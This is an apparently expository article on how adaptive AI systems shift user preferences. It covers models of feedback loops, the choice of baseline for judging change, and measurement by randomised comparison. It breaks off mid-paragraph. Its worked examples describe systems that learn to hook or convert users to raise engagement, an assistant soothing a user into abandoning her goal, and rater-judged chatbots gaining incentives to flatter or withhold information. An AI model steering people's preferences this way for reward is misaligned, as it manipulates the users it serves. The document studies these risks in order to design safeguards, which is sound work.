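# Design safeguards against induced preference drift in adaptive AI systems

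## How adaptive systems change what people want, and what a personal world adds

An adaptive system is software that changes its output according to a person's past responses. The most familiar kind is the recommender, which chooses what a person sees, such as the next video or the order of posts in a feed. A chatbot that keeps notes on earlier conversations is also adaptive. These systems respond to their users' tastes and, over time, also change those tastes. Someone who opens a video app for cooking clips may care a lot about professional wrestling a year later, perhaps partly because of what the app kept offering.

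Preference drift is gradual change in what a person wants. Much of it has nothing to do with software, since people age, move house, have children and get bored. The induced shift is the part that would not have happened without the system. Measuring it requires a baseline, a sequence of preferences over time to compare against, and researchers disagree about which baseline to use. In the broad sense, a preference is what a person would choose or endorse, but many studies measure only what the person currently clicks on, because platforms record clicks.

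A safeguard cannot aim for zero influence. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that choosing a recommender also means choosing an influence on its users. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) goes further, arguing that people form many of their wants through dealings with tools, media and each other, so there is no finished set of preferences for a system to leave alone. Some products, such as language tutors and therapy chatbots, are meant to influence their users. Designers therefore have to decide which changes to guard against and find out what is causing them.

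### The loop

A hypothetical news feed has one reader, Maria, and shows her one article at a time. When she clicks on an article or scrolls past it, the software updates its estimate of what she likes and uses that estimate to choose the next one. Maria's interests also change a little. After reading about a local corruption trial, she wants to know how it ends.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) model this as two updates in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*. Let μₜ be Maria's interests at step t, and θₜ the feed's model of how she will respond. Her response cₜ depends on μₜ. In the first update, the feed's next model, θₜ₊₁, depends on θₜ, the article and cₜ. Traditional research on recommenders models only this update. Jiang and colleagues add a second, in which her next interests, μₜ₊₁, may depend on μₜ, the article and cₜ. Her next response then reflects interests that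 the feed's earlier choices helped to produce, and the feed learns from that response.

The feed's policy is the rule it uses to choose the next article based on what it has observed. The reward is the number that training teaches the system to increase, in this example one point per click. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to raise total reward over a sequence of actions. Here, the software tries different sequences of articles and adjusts its policy towards those that collect more clicks. The horizon is how many future steps count when training scores an action. A myopic system has a horizon of one, so its training counts only the reward from the next step.

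Whether a system rewarded for clicks learns to change what a user wants depends partly on its horizon, the number of articles over which it tries to maximize clicks. Suppose Maria clicks on 40% of articles from a varied mix and only 20% of celebrity scandals, but three scandals in a row would get her hooked, and after that she would click on 80% of them. Over three articles, the mix gets 1.2 clicks on average and the scandals get 0.6. Over ten articles, the mix gets 4 and the scandals get 6.2. With these invented figures, hooking Maria produces more clicks once the horizon reaches five articles. A system with a horizon at least that long will learn to hook her without being instructed to, provided it happens to show scandals for long enough during training for the extra clicks to appear.

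### When changing the person pays

A system has a control incentive over something if influencing that thing would help it earn reward. Maria's feed has a control incentive over her tastes at a horizon of ten. Carroll and colleagues give reasons why some tastes earn more reward than others. A platform may hold more content for one taste than for another, and a strong liking produces more engagement than a mild one. A third reason, from their simulation, is that predictable users are easier to engage.

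An adaptive system can change what people want even when its reward is not clicks. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction. During that training, soothing her worries about her health produced more satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well, so the assistant soothes her, and Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. Because her satisfaction is real, the assistant would do well in a survey, even if Alice would have been horrified by the outcome when she gave the original instruction.

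In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call the media version of this "user tampering" and reproduce it in a simulation.

Designers have to address this cause mostly in training, because a warning label on Alice's assistant would not change what the system is rewarded for. They can shorten the horizon over which the system maximizes reward, or change the reward so that the system gains nothing by changing a person's preferences. They can also subtract a penalty for predicted preference shifts, which requires a user model, a learned model that predicts a person's choices and how their preferences will change.

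### When exposure is enough

In 1968 someone attended a course at Oregon State University covered from head to foot in a black bag. The other students were hostile at first and friendly later on. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, use the story to introduce the mere-exposure effect, the tendency of people to like what they encounter often. They turn it into an equation:

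πₜ₊₁ = πₜ + γ(vₜ − πₜ)

Here πₜ is a list of numbers describing the person's preferences, vₜ is a matching list describing the item on the screen, and γ is a fraction between 0 and 1. Each showing moves the person's preferences a fraction γ of the remaining distance towards the item. If γ is 1%, showing the same item a hundred times closes about 63% of the gap.

The equation has no reward term, so a myopic feed would move Maria in this way, and so would a feed that picked articles at random. Jiang and colleagues get a similar result from a different model, in which clicking on an item raises a person's interest in it and ignoring it lowers that interest. Interests became extreme even under random selection, though much more slowly than when the system always served the items it expected the person to like most.

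The laboratory effect is well established, with about 200 studies in its first three decades, but many of them used material that meant nothing to the participants, such as Japanese characters for people who read no Japanese. Curmei and colleagues do not claim that their equation fits data from real recommenders. Liking also reaches a peak, according to *Ex2Vec* (2023), a paper on recommenders, and more repetition after that can lead to satiation. This limits the effect of repeating one song or headline more than it limits the effect of a feed that keeps finding new songs of the same sort.

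Recent work on chatbots points the same way. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a language model on five consecutive days. How close they felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, changed mainly with repeated use and depended less on whether the model tailored its answers to them. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. These are attitudes towards a chatbot and the study was short, so it offers only indirect support for a claim about tastes in general.

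When exposure causes preferences to shift, the system may have no incentive to shift them that designers could remove. Designers then have to keep what the person encounters varied, or measure the shift as it happens. A penalty on predicted shifts can also help, since it applies whatever the cause.

### When the system misreads a response

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host. A guest has absent-mindedly eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host, who wants only to please, refills the bowl, while the guest hopes somebody will take it away. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, the user automatically continues to the next one. The reflective side decides whether to continue only when the item does not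 appeal to the impulsive side. A longer session may therefore mean a happier user or a less happy one, and session length alone doesn't show which. The platform in the model has no profit motive and tries to maximise the user's welfare, but it still goes wrong because it treats behaviour as preference.

Clicks can also mislead because people click for different reasons. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click on the same three articles about student politics, one because she cares about politics and the other because his friends appear in the cover photos. The feed has identical records of the two, but the first student is more likely to read an article on federal politics.

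A system's misreading of a person turns into drift when the system acts on it. The student with the photographed friends gets politics every day, and the exposure starts to change what he wants. His own clicks may add to the change. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people come to value an option more after choosing it, most often when their initial preference was weak or uncertain. After a few months, the feed's estimate of him, wrong at first, may have become correct. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, identifies separating stable preferences from passing noise as the key challenge for language models that learn continually from their users.

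This cause calls for better evidence about what the person wants. A designer can ask people, while the chips are out of reach, what they would endorse, use what they said before the system had much effect on them, or consult others who know them well. People can also correct the system's picture of them if they can see it. Training on users' ratings does not by itself solve the problem, because a rating can be as impulsive as a click.

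A reader's drift can have all three causes at once, and the trend in her clicks may look the same in each case. Changing one thing at a time can roughly separate them. If the drift disappears when the system is no longer rewarded for her later responses, an incentive probably caused it. If it continues when articles are chosen at random, exposure is the more likely cause. If it stops when the system asks her before updating its estimate of what she wants, that suggests the system was misreading her.

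### Personal worlds

A personal world is a largely or wholly artificial environment that a system builds for one person, its occupant, and keeps adjusting to that person. Nobody has built one. In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed giving everybody one to avoid a problem in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values.

He divides that effort into three tasks: learning each person's values, combining them in a way that everyone can accept, and building a system that acts on the result. He assumes that someone will solve the first. He thinks the second is probably impossible without sacrificing some people's interests, so he drops it. Instead, a superintelligent AI would run a separate simulated universe for each person and keep adjusting it to that person's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what the person would want after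 learning more and thinking longer.

Personal worlds have an obvious appeal for people whose values conflict. Someone who wants a quiet, devout village and someone who wants a city busy all night cannot both have their way in the same place, and a compromise would fully satisfy neither. In separate worlds, neither has to compromise. An occupant could be a king or a slave, and could ask for danger and hardship as well as comfort. Gârbacea makes a milder version of this argument for chatbots. If 60% of the people who rate a model's answers prefer direct ones and 40% prefer careful caveats, training on the pooled ratings produces direct answers for everyone.

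In Yampolskiy's sketch, occupants might be software copies of people, or living people with robots looking after their bodies. The other inhabitants could be simulated characters with no inner life. He thinks it would probably be desirable for occupants to forget, by some technical means, that they are in a simulation, so that they do not come to feel that only their own minds are real.

The proposal addresses conflict between people, but it leaves in place the feedback loop in which each world adjusts to its occupant's values while those values adjust to the world. Yampolskiy recognizes part of the danger and explicitly assumes a well-aligned AI that will not tamper with the occupant to raise its own feedback score. That assumption covers drift that would raise the score, but not drift from exposure. It covers drift from misreading only if the system has learned the occupant's values correctly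 and continues to do so as they change.

### How a personal world differs from a feed

Most research on induced drift concerns feeds and, more recently, chatbots. A safeguard that works for those may fail in a personal world, which differs from a feed in six ways. These differences are matters of degree, and someone who spends every evening with a companion app already experiences a few of them.

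- The system has nearly total control of experience. Maria closes her feed and goes to work, where colleagues and weather and bills pull her tastes in other directions. In a personal world the system supplies the colleagues and the weather. It also sets the range of options from which the occupant chooses, so even a free choice carries its influence.

- Exposure lasts for decades. The participants in the study by Akbulut and colleagues talked to a chatbot for less than two hours in all. Forty years of waking life is more than 200,000 hours. A shift too small for any study to detect in a week could become large over that time, and a system with a long horizon could recover the cost of very slow steering. People also change a great deal in forty years without any help, which makes the induced part harder to pick out.

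- There is no outside life to compare with. Before the 2018 US election, as Kanwal and Tran recount, researchers had some people deactivate Facebook and found that their political polarisation fell and their reported well-being rose. Nobody can switch off a personal world for a few weeks and leave the rest of the occupant's life in place. The occupant is no better off as a judge. Gârbacea remarks that even satisfied users of ordinary chatbots lack a counterfactual, and an occupant who has forgotten the outside world could not so much as imagine one.

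- The companions are artificial. Recommenders know a great deal about their users, yet most people feel no deep attachment to them. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, argue that mutual shaping grows much stronger when a person sees the AI as a social partner in a lasting relationship: one who remembers, whom nobody else could replace, and whose behaviour affects the person's own life and answers to it in turn. They add that the subject has had surprisingly little empirical study. In a personal world one policy could direct every friend, rival and teacher the occupant has, and a change of fashion among them would be one more action open to the system.

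- The system makes content to order. A recommender can only choose from what exists. Kleinberg and colleagues already find their party host too tame a comparison for today's platforms, and suggest one who could bioengineer the chips. Generated worlds come closer to that. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) presents a research preview in which users describe a scene, enter it as live video and steer it with typed actions, with no preset limit on the length of a session. Made-to-order content does weaken one incentive, because a system that can produce anything has less reason to push people towards tastes that happen to be well stocked. Strong and predictable tastes would still pay better than mild or erratic ones.

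- There are few independent witnesses. Friends notice when someone has changed, and outside researchers can audit a feed that millions of people use. The inhabitants of a personal world belong to the system, which may also keep the only full record of what the occupant used to want. Yampolskiy would allow some exceptions: occupants could visit one another's worlds or agree to share one, and other conscious beings, inside and outside, could review how well a world serves the person living in it.

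## Deciding which preference changes to guard against

Suppose a reviewer enters a personal world after twenty years with a record of what the occupant wanted on her first day. The occupant has taken up the cello, become more patient, lost interest in her sister, and come to believe that the moon landings were fake. The reviewer needs a standard for deciding which of these changes count against the system. The designer needed the same standard at the start, because nobody can penalise harmful shifts without first deciding which shifts are harmful.

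Five obvious candidates for the baseline are the preferences a person starts with, those she would have developed without the system, those she has at the moment, those she ends up with, and those she would have if she were better informed and thinking clearly. Each works in some cases and gives an alarming answer in others.

### A model in which the person's scoring changes

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with one fixed reward function. In the 2024 paper that introduced Alice and her diet, Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each state of mind the person could be in. Their model, a "dynamic reward Markov decision process", has five parts: the possible circumstances s, the person's possible states of mind θ, the system's possible actions a, a rule giving the probabilities of the next s and θ after each action, and the family of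 reward functions. (Jiang and colleagues used θ for the feed's model of its reader, but here it describes the person.) A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning rewards from human feedback cannot cleanly separate them.

A person can score the same action differently before and after their preferences change, so the designer has to decide which version's score counts. Suppose that at each step, Bob's feed can either show him conspiracy content or not. Bob initially gives −100 to a step with conspiracy content and +10 to a step without it. Seeing it once converts him, and he then gives +100 to a step with it and −100 to a step without it, although a single step without it would restore his original preferences.

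Suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time. After two steps, showing him conspiracy content has a total score of 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Converting him scores higher from the third step onwards, with 100 compared with 30 after three steps and 800 compared with 100 after ten. The converted Bob is delighted with this outcome, which the original Bob would have hated. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best for every version of the person that the system could bring about.

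The other main example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is doing nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life and rate every step of it −10.

The table lists the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare. It shows what a system would do with an unconverted Bob and an ambitious Derek under each one, assuming a horizon of at least three steps for objectives that take future steps into account.

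| Objective | Who scores each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The version present at that step | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The version at the end | Convert him | Make him a poet, but stop at the last step |
| Initial reward | The version at the start | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Natural shifts reward | The versions expected without the system | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
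| Constrained real-time reward | The version present, with any influence on preferences forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The version present, looking one step ahead | Leave him alone | Make him a poet |
| Privileged reward | One version the designer picks as correct | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every version the system could produce, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

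Let R(a; θ) be the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to action a, leaving outside circumstances out of the notation. Over n steps, numbered from 0, the system maximises the expected value of one of these sums:

- real-time reward: Σₜ R(aₜ; θₜ)
- initial reward: Σₜ R(aₜ; θ₀)
- final reward: Σₜ R(aₜ; θₙ)
- natural shifts reward: Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | no system) · R(aₜ; θ)

The actions are the same in every line, and only the person doing the scoring differs.

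### Starting preferences

A user already had her starting preferences when she agreed to use the system, and the system played no part in forming them. A system whose standard for a good outcome never changes would also seem to have no incentive to change her preferences. Under this baseline, Bob's feed does not try to change his preferences, and Alice's assistant keeps refusing to order junk food.

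The main objection is lock-in, which means holding a person to old preferences after she has good reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learned what he wanted when he approved of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. If Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist when his feed learned his tastes, the feed would pull him back each time he wavered. Retraining on fresh preferences may not help, because a person whose preferences are locked in will report the old ones when asked.

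A system can also lock in people's preferences by keeping them from new experiences. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues describe, players come to enjoy whichever task they do. A player who cares only about delivering plates might pick up an onion in passing, raise the team's score and discover that she likes handling onions. A robot partner that serves her initial preferences has an incentive to block her way to the onions. In a personal world, the system could avoid introducing the friend who would have changed her mind, and she would see no sign of it.

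An assistant can produce lock-in without anybody rewarding it for steering, as Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, show with a mathematical model. Let V be a user's values and M the assistant's picture of them, which it updates by a running average:

Mₜ₊₁ = (1 − λ)Mₜ + λVₜ

When λ is small, the picture goes out of date. At each step the assistant's influence moves the user by α(M − V), back towards that old picture. Learning from the outside world moves her by w(E − V), towards the values E that suit current conditions. If conditions change by a steady amount v per step, and other influences are set aside, these equations leave her trailing behind by

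(v/w)(1 + α/λ)

Without the assistant, she would trail by v/w. With the invented values α = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, she trails six times as far. Whether real assistants pull this hard is unknown. In a personal world, the system also supplies the outside conditions. If it builds them from its model of the occupant, E equals M, and both forces pull her towards the past.

In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Richard Pettigrew (2021) raises the same worry about human decisions. One theory of rational choice tells people to choose the plan that looks best at the start and stick to it. If that plan covers their whole life, they can never act on a new preference, and Pettigrew sees no reason why "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control.

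Derek's assistant changes his preferences rather than holding them in place. Derek is ambitious at first and values the poet's life, so serving his starting preferences means pushing him into it, which makes him hate it. The assistant then keeps him writing because it still judges the outcome by his original preferences. Carroll and colleagues point out that such examples can be made arbitrarily bad for the later person. Ignoring later preferences in the reward therefore does not stop a system from changing them.

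Starting preferences may also be poor ones. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form unintentionally. In the fable that gave the book its title, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Someone who has been poor or ill for years may enter a personal world wanting very little, and a system that protected those wants would preserve the effects of her deprivation. Not every adaptation is a distortion, however. A climber who can no longer climb and has come to love chess may simply have adjusted well. When an occupant later becomes content with whatever her world offers, that too could be either a distortion or a good adjustment.

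Some people have no settled preference to protect. *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022), a post on an Oxford University ethics blog, discusses choices, such as between careers, in which slightly improving one option would not end a person's hesitation. People resolve such choices partly by deciding what kind of person to be, and someone nudged into law may never make that decision. Other people find out what they think by choosing. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) examines a dataset of judgements about who should receive a kidney and finds gradual shifts that could come from participants working out their own views. If so, their later answers are the better guide, but if the shifts are random, a system should smooth them out. The system may not be able to tell which is the case from the record of choices.

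### Present preferences

Serving what a person wants now avoids these problems, but it gives the system credit for satisfying wants that it created, as Bob's case shows. The approach is appealing because she is the one living through the moment, and overriding her looks paternalistic. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning on engagement already come close to serving current wants, since each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks.

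A person's changing preferences can cause trouble even without outside influence. Pettigrew describes wanting to spend five minutes on social media. His second choice is not to log on, and his last is to stay for half an hour. Once he has logged on, he most wants to stay for half an hour, but afterwards he returns to his original ranking. A system that gave him what he wanted at each moment would log him on and keep him there for half an hour, the outcome he ranked last both before and after.

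Adding up scores from different moments also assumes that the scores share a scale. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which both versions of a person would rather the system left them alone, yet a system maximising the real-time total influences the person at every step but the last. It does so because the influenced version scores everything higher, giving 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. If the original Bob scored conversion well below −100 to reflect how strongly he objects to it, the converted Bob could raise his own scores in response, and there is no natural point at which the two would stop.

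### Final preferences and later endorsement

People often judge better in hindsight because they know how things turned out, and many have been grateful for a strict teacher they once resented. Scoring by final preferences makes use of that hindsight. According to Carroll and colleagues, the usual way of training chatbots resembles this objective, because raters judge an answer after reading it. That timing also gives a model an incentive to flatter its raters or hide information from them. For Bob, the result is worse than under real-time scoring. A single step is enough for conversion to raise the system's score, because the converted Bob scores that step. In Derek's case, the system stops encouraging him just before the end, presumably so that his ambitious self returns and scores the years he spent as a poet.

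In public policy, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made the case for "nudges", small changes in how officials present a choice. They proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as judged by themselves. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, takes this to mean the judgement a person would make after the nudge, with time to reflect, full evidence and no biases. He gives the example of a happily childless man whom the government nudges into adopting. The man comes to love the child and is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, even though the government pushed him towards something he did not want and relied on the push to make him want it.

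In a harsher example, Deborah has a virus that would give a child conceived now a very high chance of aggressive cancer at around age forty. If she waits three months, the risk disappears. If she conceives now, she will love the child and would not swap them for another, so she will be glad she did not wait. Few people would consider that future gladness a good reason to conceive now.

Nothing has gone wrong with the later person's thinking in these examples, so more reflection after the event would not help. The philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience explains why. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, such an experience teaches people something they could not have known without having it, and changes what they care about most. Parenthood is her standard example. Paul and Sunstein (2025) add in *As Judged by Themselves* that,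 for some of these choices, people might be happy whichever way they chose. They would then endorse whichever option they had taken, so their endorsement would not help in deciding between the options.

An obvious fix is to ask for the person's approval both before and after the change. That would block Bob's conversion and the nudge to adopt. But if Paul is right, the person asked beforehand does not fully understand the question. Her critics think she exaggerates, because someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling knows a good deal about parenthood, and anyone can talk to parents. This reply is weaker for personal worlds, since there is nobody to ask who has lived in one for forty years. Gradual change causes a further problem. The Stanford entry notes that neither coffee with a new acquaintance nor the dinner that follows transforms anyone, yet people look back on a relationship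 of several decades and find that it has transformed them. A system could similarly get approval before and after every small step toward a result the person would have refused at the start.

Pettigrew's own approach to changing values is to take a weighted average across the person's present and other selves. Suppose the childless man values his present life at 10 and life as a parent at 6. If he adopted, he would value life as a parent at 12, and if he stayed childless, he would still value his life at 10. With equal weight on the present and future selves, adopting scores 9 and loses. With three quarters of the weight on the future self, it scores 10.5 and wins. The method makes the disagreement between selves explicit but doesn't set the weights. It also needs care when a system can create one of the selves being counted, because a future self with strong enough preferences could outweigh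 all the others. Carroll and colleagues add that a system that reassesses the weights at every step could make plans that contradict each other.

### Preferences expected without the system

Comparing a person with how she would have developed without the system isolates the induced shift and leaves ordinary change alone. This is probably the most natural baseline for a designer who wants to limit a system's side effects. But it treats what would have happened without the system as the standard, and that may be bad. Kanwal and Tran give addiction, discrimination and violence as cases in which leaving people's preferences alone can do harm. The baseline also doesn't solve Derek's case. He would have stayed ambitious without the system, so a system scored by those undisturbed preferences would still make him a poet.

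Carroll and colleagues try a stricter version that forbids the system from having any effect on how a person's preferences develop. Within that limit, the system serves the person's current preferences. In most of their examples, the only policy that meets this requirement is to do nothing.

Someone also has to define "without the system." Kanwal and Tran would let the comparison vary with the setting, so a designer might compare an AI tutor with a human tutor instead of with no teaching. A designer could compare a feed with a plain chronological list. The occupant of a personal world has no outside life to compare with, so a designer would need a substitute, such as the changes typical of similar people outside. An occupant who moved in because she wanted a different life could fairly object to that comparison. Carroll and colleagues recommend more caution about influence when inaction is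 this hard to define.

### Idealised preferences

Yampolskiy's personal worlds would follow each occupant's idealised preferences. Philosophers have described a similar standard, the judgement of someone calm, impartial and fully informed. Bob's conversion could in principle fail such a standard and Charlie's recovery could meet it, because the standard does not depend on what either man wants at a given time.

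A system can't ask a person's ideal self what she prefers, so it would have to infer this from the actual person's behaviour. That means separating her values from her mistakes, and Carroll and colleagues cite results showing that this is impossible in general without further assumptions. Those assumptions are disputed even in ordinary cases. In an example Pettigrew discusses, someone pays £140 a month into a pension and could pay £200, but would rather have the money now because she cares much less about her retired self. Some theorists call this a bias and would remove it before asking what she wants, in which case her ideal self would raise her contributions. Others think the preference should be respected, which would leave her contributions unchanged.

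Trying to satisfy a person's ideal preferences can also move the person away from them, as happened to Derek. A designer can still use the approach for narrow corrections, such as asking what Bob would want if he knew that a story was false. But using it to guide a person's whole life gives enormous power to whoever defines the ideal.

### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that avoids choosing between versions. Let V(π; θ) be the expected total score that a person in state of mind θ gives to policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

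V(π; θ) ≥ V(inaction; θ) for every θ the system could bring about

Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD has the designer pick a Pareto-optimal one, meaning it cannot be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

The rule works well for Taylor, who cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career they chose, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. An assistant may therefore encourage either career, since no version of Taylor would rather have gone without the encouragement.

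Bob's case is more typical. By the original Bob's scoring, each step of conspiracy content scores 110 points lower than leaving him alone, so he vetoes any policy that includes it. One objector is enough to block a policy, and the more versions of a person a system could produce, the more potential objectors there are. Even versions that would never exist under the policy count. If a tutor could turn a pupil into someone who despises learning, that hypothetical pupil can veto the lessons. Inaction always passes because it is compared with itself, and often nothing else passes. Kanwal and Tran object that a criterion that keeps recommending inaction is of little use for real systems. Carroll and colleagues accept that it is very conservative, and suggest that if no useful action passes, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

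The difficulty is worst in a personal world, where a system with nearly total control of experience could produce an enormous range of people, including fanatics, and each of these people would have a veto. Their baseline for comparison, inaction, is again undefined.

### Preferences about being changed

The occupant may also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. A smoker who wishes she did not want cigarettes has one, as does someone who is happy for argument, but not repetition, to change her politics. Meta-preferences can concern how a change comes about, which the other baselines mostly ignore. People in Carroll and colleagues' model cannot state meta-preferences directly, which the paper counts as a limitation.

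Pettigrew doubts that meta-preferences can settle the matter, because they often change together with the preferences they are about. The childless man prefers to be someone who puts his friends first, but as a father he would prefer to be someone who puts his child first. In response to a similar worry, the economist David George, whom Carroll and colleagues discuss, said that most changes affect what people want but not what they want to want. Both can be right about different cases. The smoker's wish will probably persist through continued smoking, while a religious conversion is likely to change both levels at once. Meta-preferences should therefore protect people better from new cravings than from changes in identity.

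Kanwal and Tran put meta-preferences at the centre of their scheme. The system tries to improve a person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, but may use only policies that satisfy five constraints:

- Inner coherence. People have passing wants, practical goals, commitments tied to their identity, and broad values. If D measures how far these disagree at a given time, the total Σₜ γᵗD(θₜ, sₜ) must stay below a set tolerance. Here sₜ is the person's situation, including her beliefs, and γ, at most 1, can give distant conflict less weight.
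- Reflective endorsement. When the person looks back from her last state of mind, θ_T, her dissatisfaction with how things went must stay below a tolerance.
- Bounded influence. Both the total shift away from a baseline and its speed have limits.
- Epistemic integrity. The expected error in the factual beliefs behind her preferences must not grow. Moral disagreement does not count as error.
- Empowerment. The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

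Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as in the case of the childless father, because the system has shaped the person giving the verdict. A system can meet the constraint by improving that person's life or by making them easier to please. The converted Bob would report no dissatisfaction. He might also do well on inner coherence, because a wholehearted believer often has fewer inner conflicts than a doubter. Kanwal and Tran mention asking over a period instead of once, but the answers will be the same if the whole period falls after the conversion.

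The other constraints should stop Bob's conversion, because conspiracy theories add factual errors and the change is large and sudden. The occupant who lost interest in her sister is harder to protect. Suppose her artificial friends were better company than her sister, a little more so each year, nobody ever told her anything false, and she has no regrets. Only the limit on total influence might catch this, and Kanwal and Tran leave its size and baseline for others to set. Designers can therefore treat later regret as evidence that something went wrong, but they should give little weight to later approval from someone the system has been shaping for years. They could also consult the occupant's earlier preferences, for example through an advance directive written before she moved in.

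### When changing the person is the purpose

Some systems exist to change what people want. Students come to value subjects that once bored them, and universities advertise this as a benefit. A therapist who changed none of a client's preferences would often have failed. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea back to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should shape desire through habit, and they note that public health campaigns aim to make people want fewer cigarettes. A general ban on induced preference changes would outlaw AI tutors and therapy chatbots, and it would do the most harm to people whose preferences are making them miserable.

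No formula applied to the scores alone can distinguish such cases from Bob's. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when tired, but once energised she is glad of them and wants more, even for times when she will be tired again. Her scores are the same as Bob's, −100 for the first nudge and +100 for later ones. Many people would still approve of the trainer and condemn the feed, though some would side with the tired Diana and tell the trainer to leave her in peace.

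The difference between Diana's case and Bob's depends on facts that the scores leave out. Diana presumably signed up for a trainer and knows what it is trying to do. Bob never asked for conspiracy theories, which changed him partly by misinforming him. A designer can include such facts in the specification by recording which changes the person has asked for and treating other induced shifts as suspect by default. The cello teacher in a personal world would then be allowed to change the occupant's taste in music but not her feelings about her sister. For unrequested shifts, the default could be the preferences the person would be expected to have without the system, or the nearest available substitute, with exceptions for changes such as recovery from an addiction. Those exceptions are moral judgements, so someone has to defend them on moral grounds.

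Permissions of this kind will not have clear limits. Help with grief may also change how the person who asked for it feels about her whole family, and an occupant who asks to become more patient may also become easier for the system to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any objective will be right in every case, but they do not consider the problem hopeless. People help friends through divorces, conversions and career changes without a theory of which self to serve, mostly in ways the friends find acceptable.

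## Measuring how far a system has shifted preferences

To use the preferences a person would have had without the system as a baseline, a designer has to estimate something nobody can observe. Researchers base the estimate on other people. They record everyone's preferences at the start, assign each person at random to the system or to a comparison group on another policy, measure everyone again later, and subtract:

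induced shift = (exposed group's change) − (comparison group's change)

Suppose people rate their interest in celebrity scandals from 0 to 1. Readers of the feed under test start at an average of 0.30 and finish at 0.36. A comparison group, which sees articles in order of publication, goes from 0.30 to 0.32. The comparison group's rise of 0.02 happened without the feed, perhaps because of a celebrity divorce in the news, so the induced shift is 0.06 minus 0.02, or 0.04.

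Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If readers picked their own feeds, people who were already growing keen on scandals might pick the feed with more of them, and the difference between the groups would then include a change that was coming anyway. The choice of comparison policy matters too, because any effect the two policies share cancels out, so comparing two feeds in the same app doesn't measure the effect of having the app.

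The result is also an average. A shift of 0.04 could mean that everyone moved by 0.04, or that one person in ten moved by 0.4 and the rest did not move. An average of zero could result from a feed that pushes half its readers one way and half the other, so it helps to check whether answers have spread out more in the exposed group.

### Why clicks are not enough

Platforms already record clicks, but subtracting those instead of survey answers can misstate how far preferences have shifted, because clicks also depend on what the system offers. Suppose Maria clicks on half the wrestling articles in her feed. If the feed goes from showing her 10 a week to 20, her clicks double while her taste stays the same. Dividing clicks by articles shown corrects for this, but not for a feed that gets better at picking the wrestling articles she will like, or that moves them to the top of the screen. Her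 click rate could then rise to 70% without her becoming any keener on wrestling.

Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, tried to separate the effects of taste and recommendation on Netflix viewing, using a model fitted to two million users. They compared the chance that a user watches a title recommended to them with the chance that an average user watches it without a recommendation. Existing taste accounted for 51.3% of the gap. The rest came from recommendation, with 6.8% due to the effect that recommending a title has on anybody and 41.9% due to aiming recommendations at people who respond to them especially strongly. The split relies on the assumption that once the model accounts for what the recommender knows about a user, the remaining variation in what the recommender shows is as good as random.

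A researcher can avoid much of this difficulty by asking about preferences outside the app, or by offering both groups the same fixed menu before and after. Any difference in their choices then can't come from what the system is offering at the time.

### What experiments have found

A set of YouTube experiments shows the gap between behaviour and attitudes. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built an imitation of the site and had people watch up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage. After each video, participants chose the next from four recommendations. For some, three of the four took the same side as the last video, while others got two from each side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

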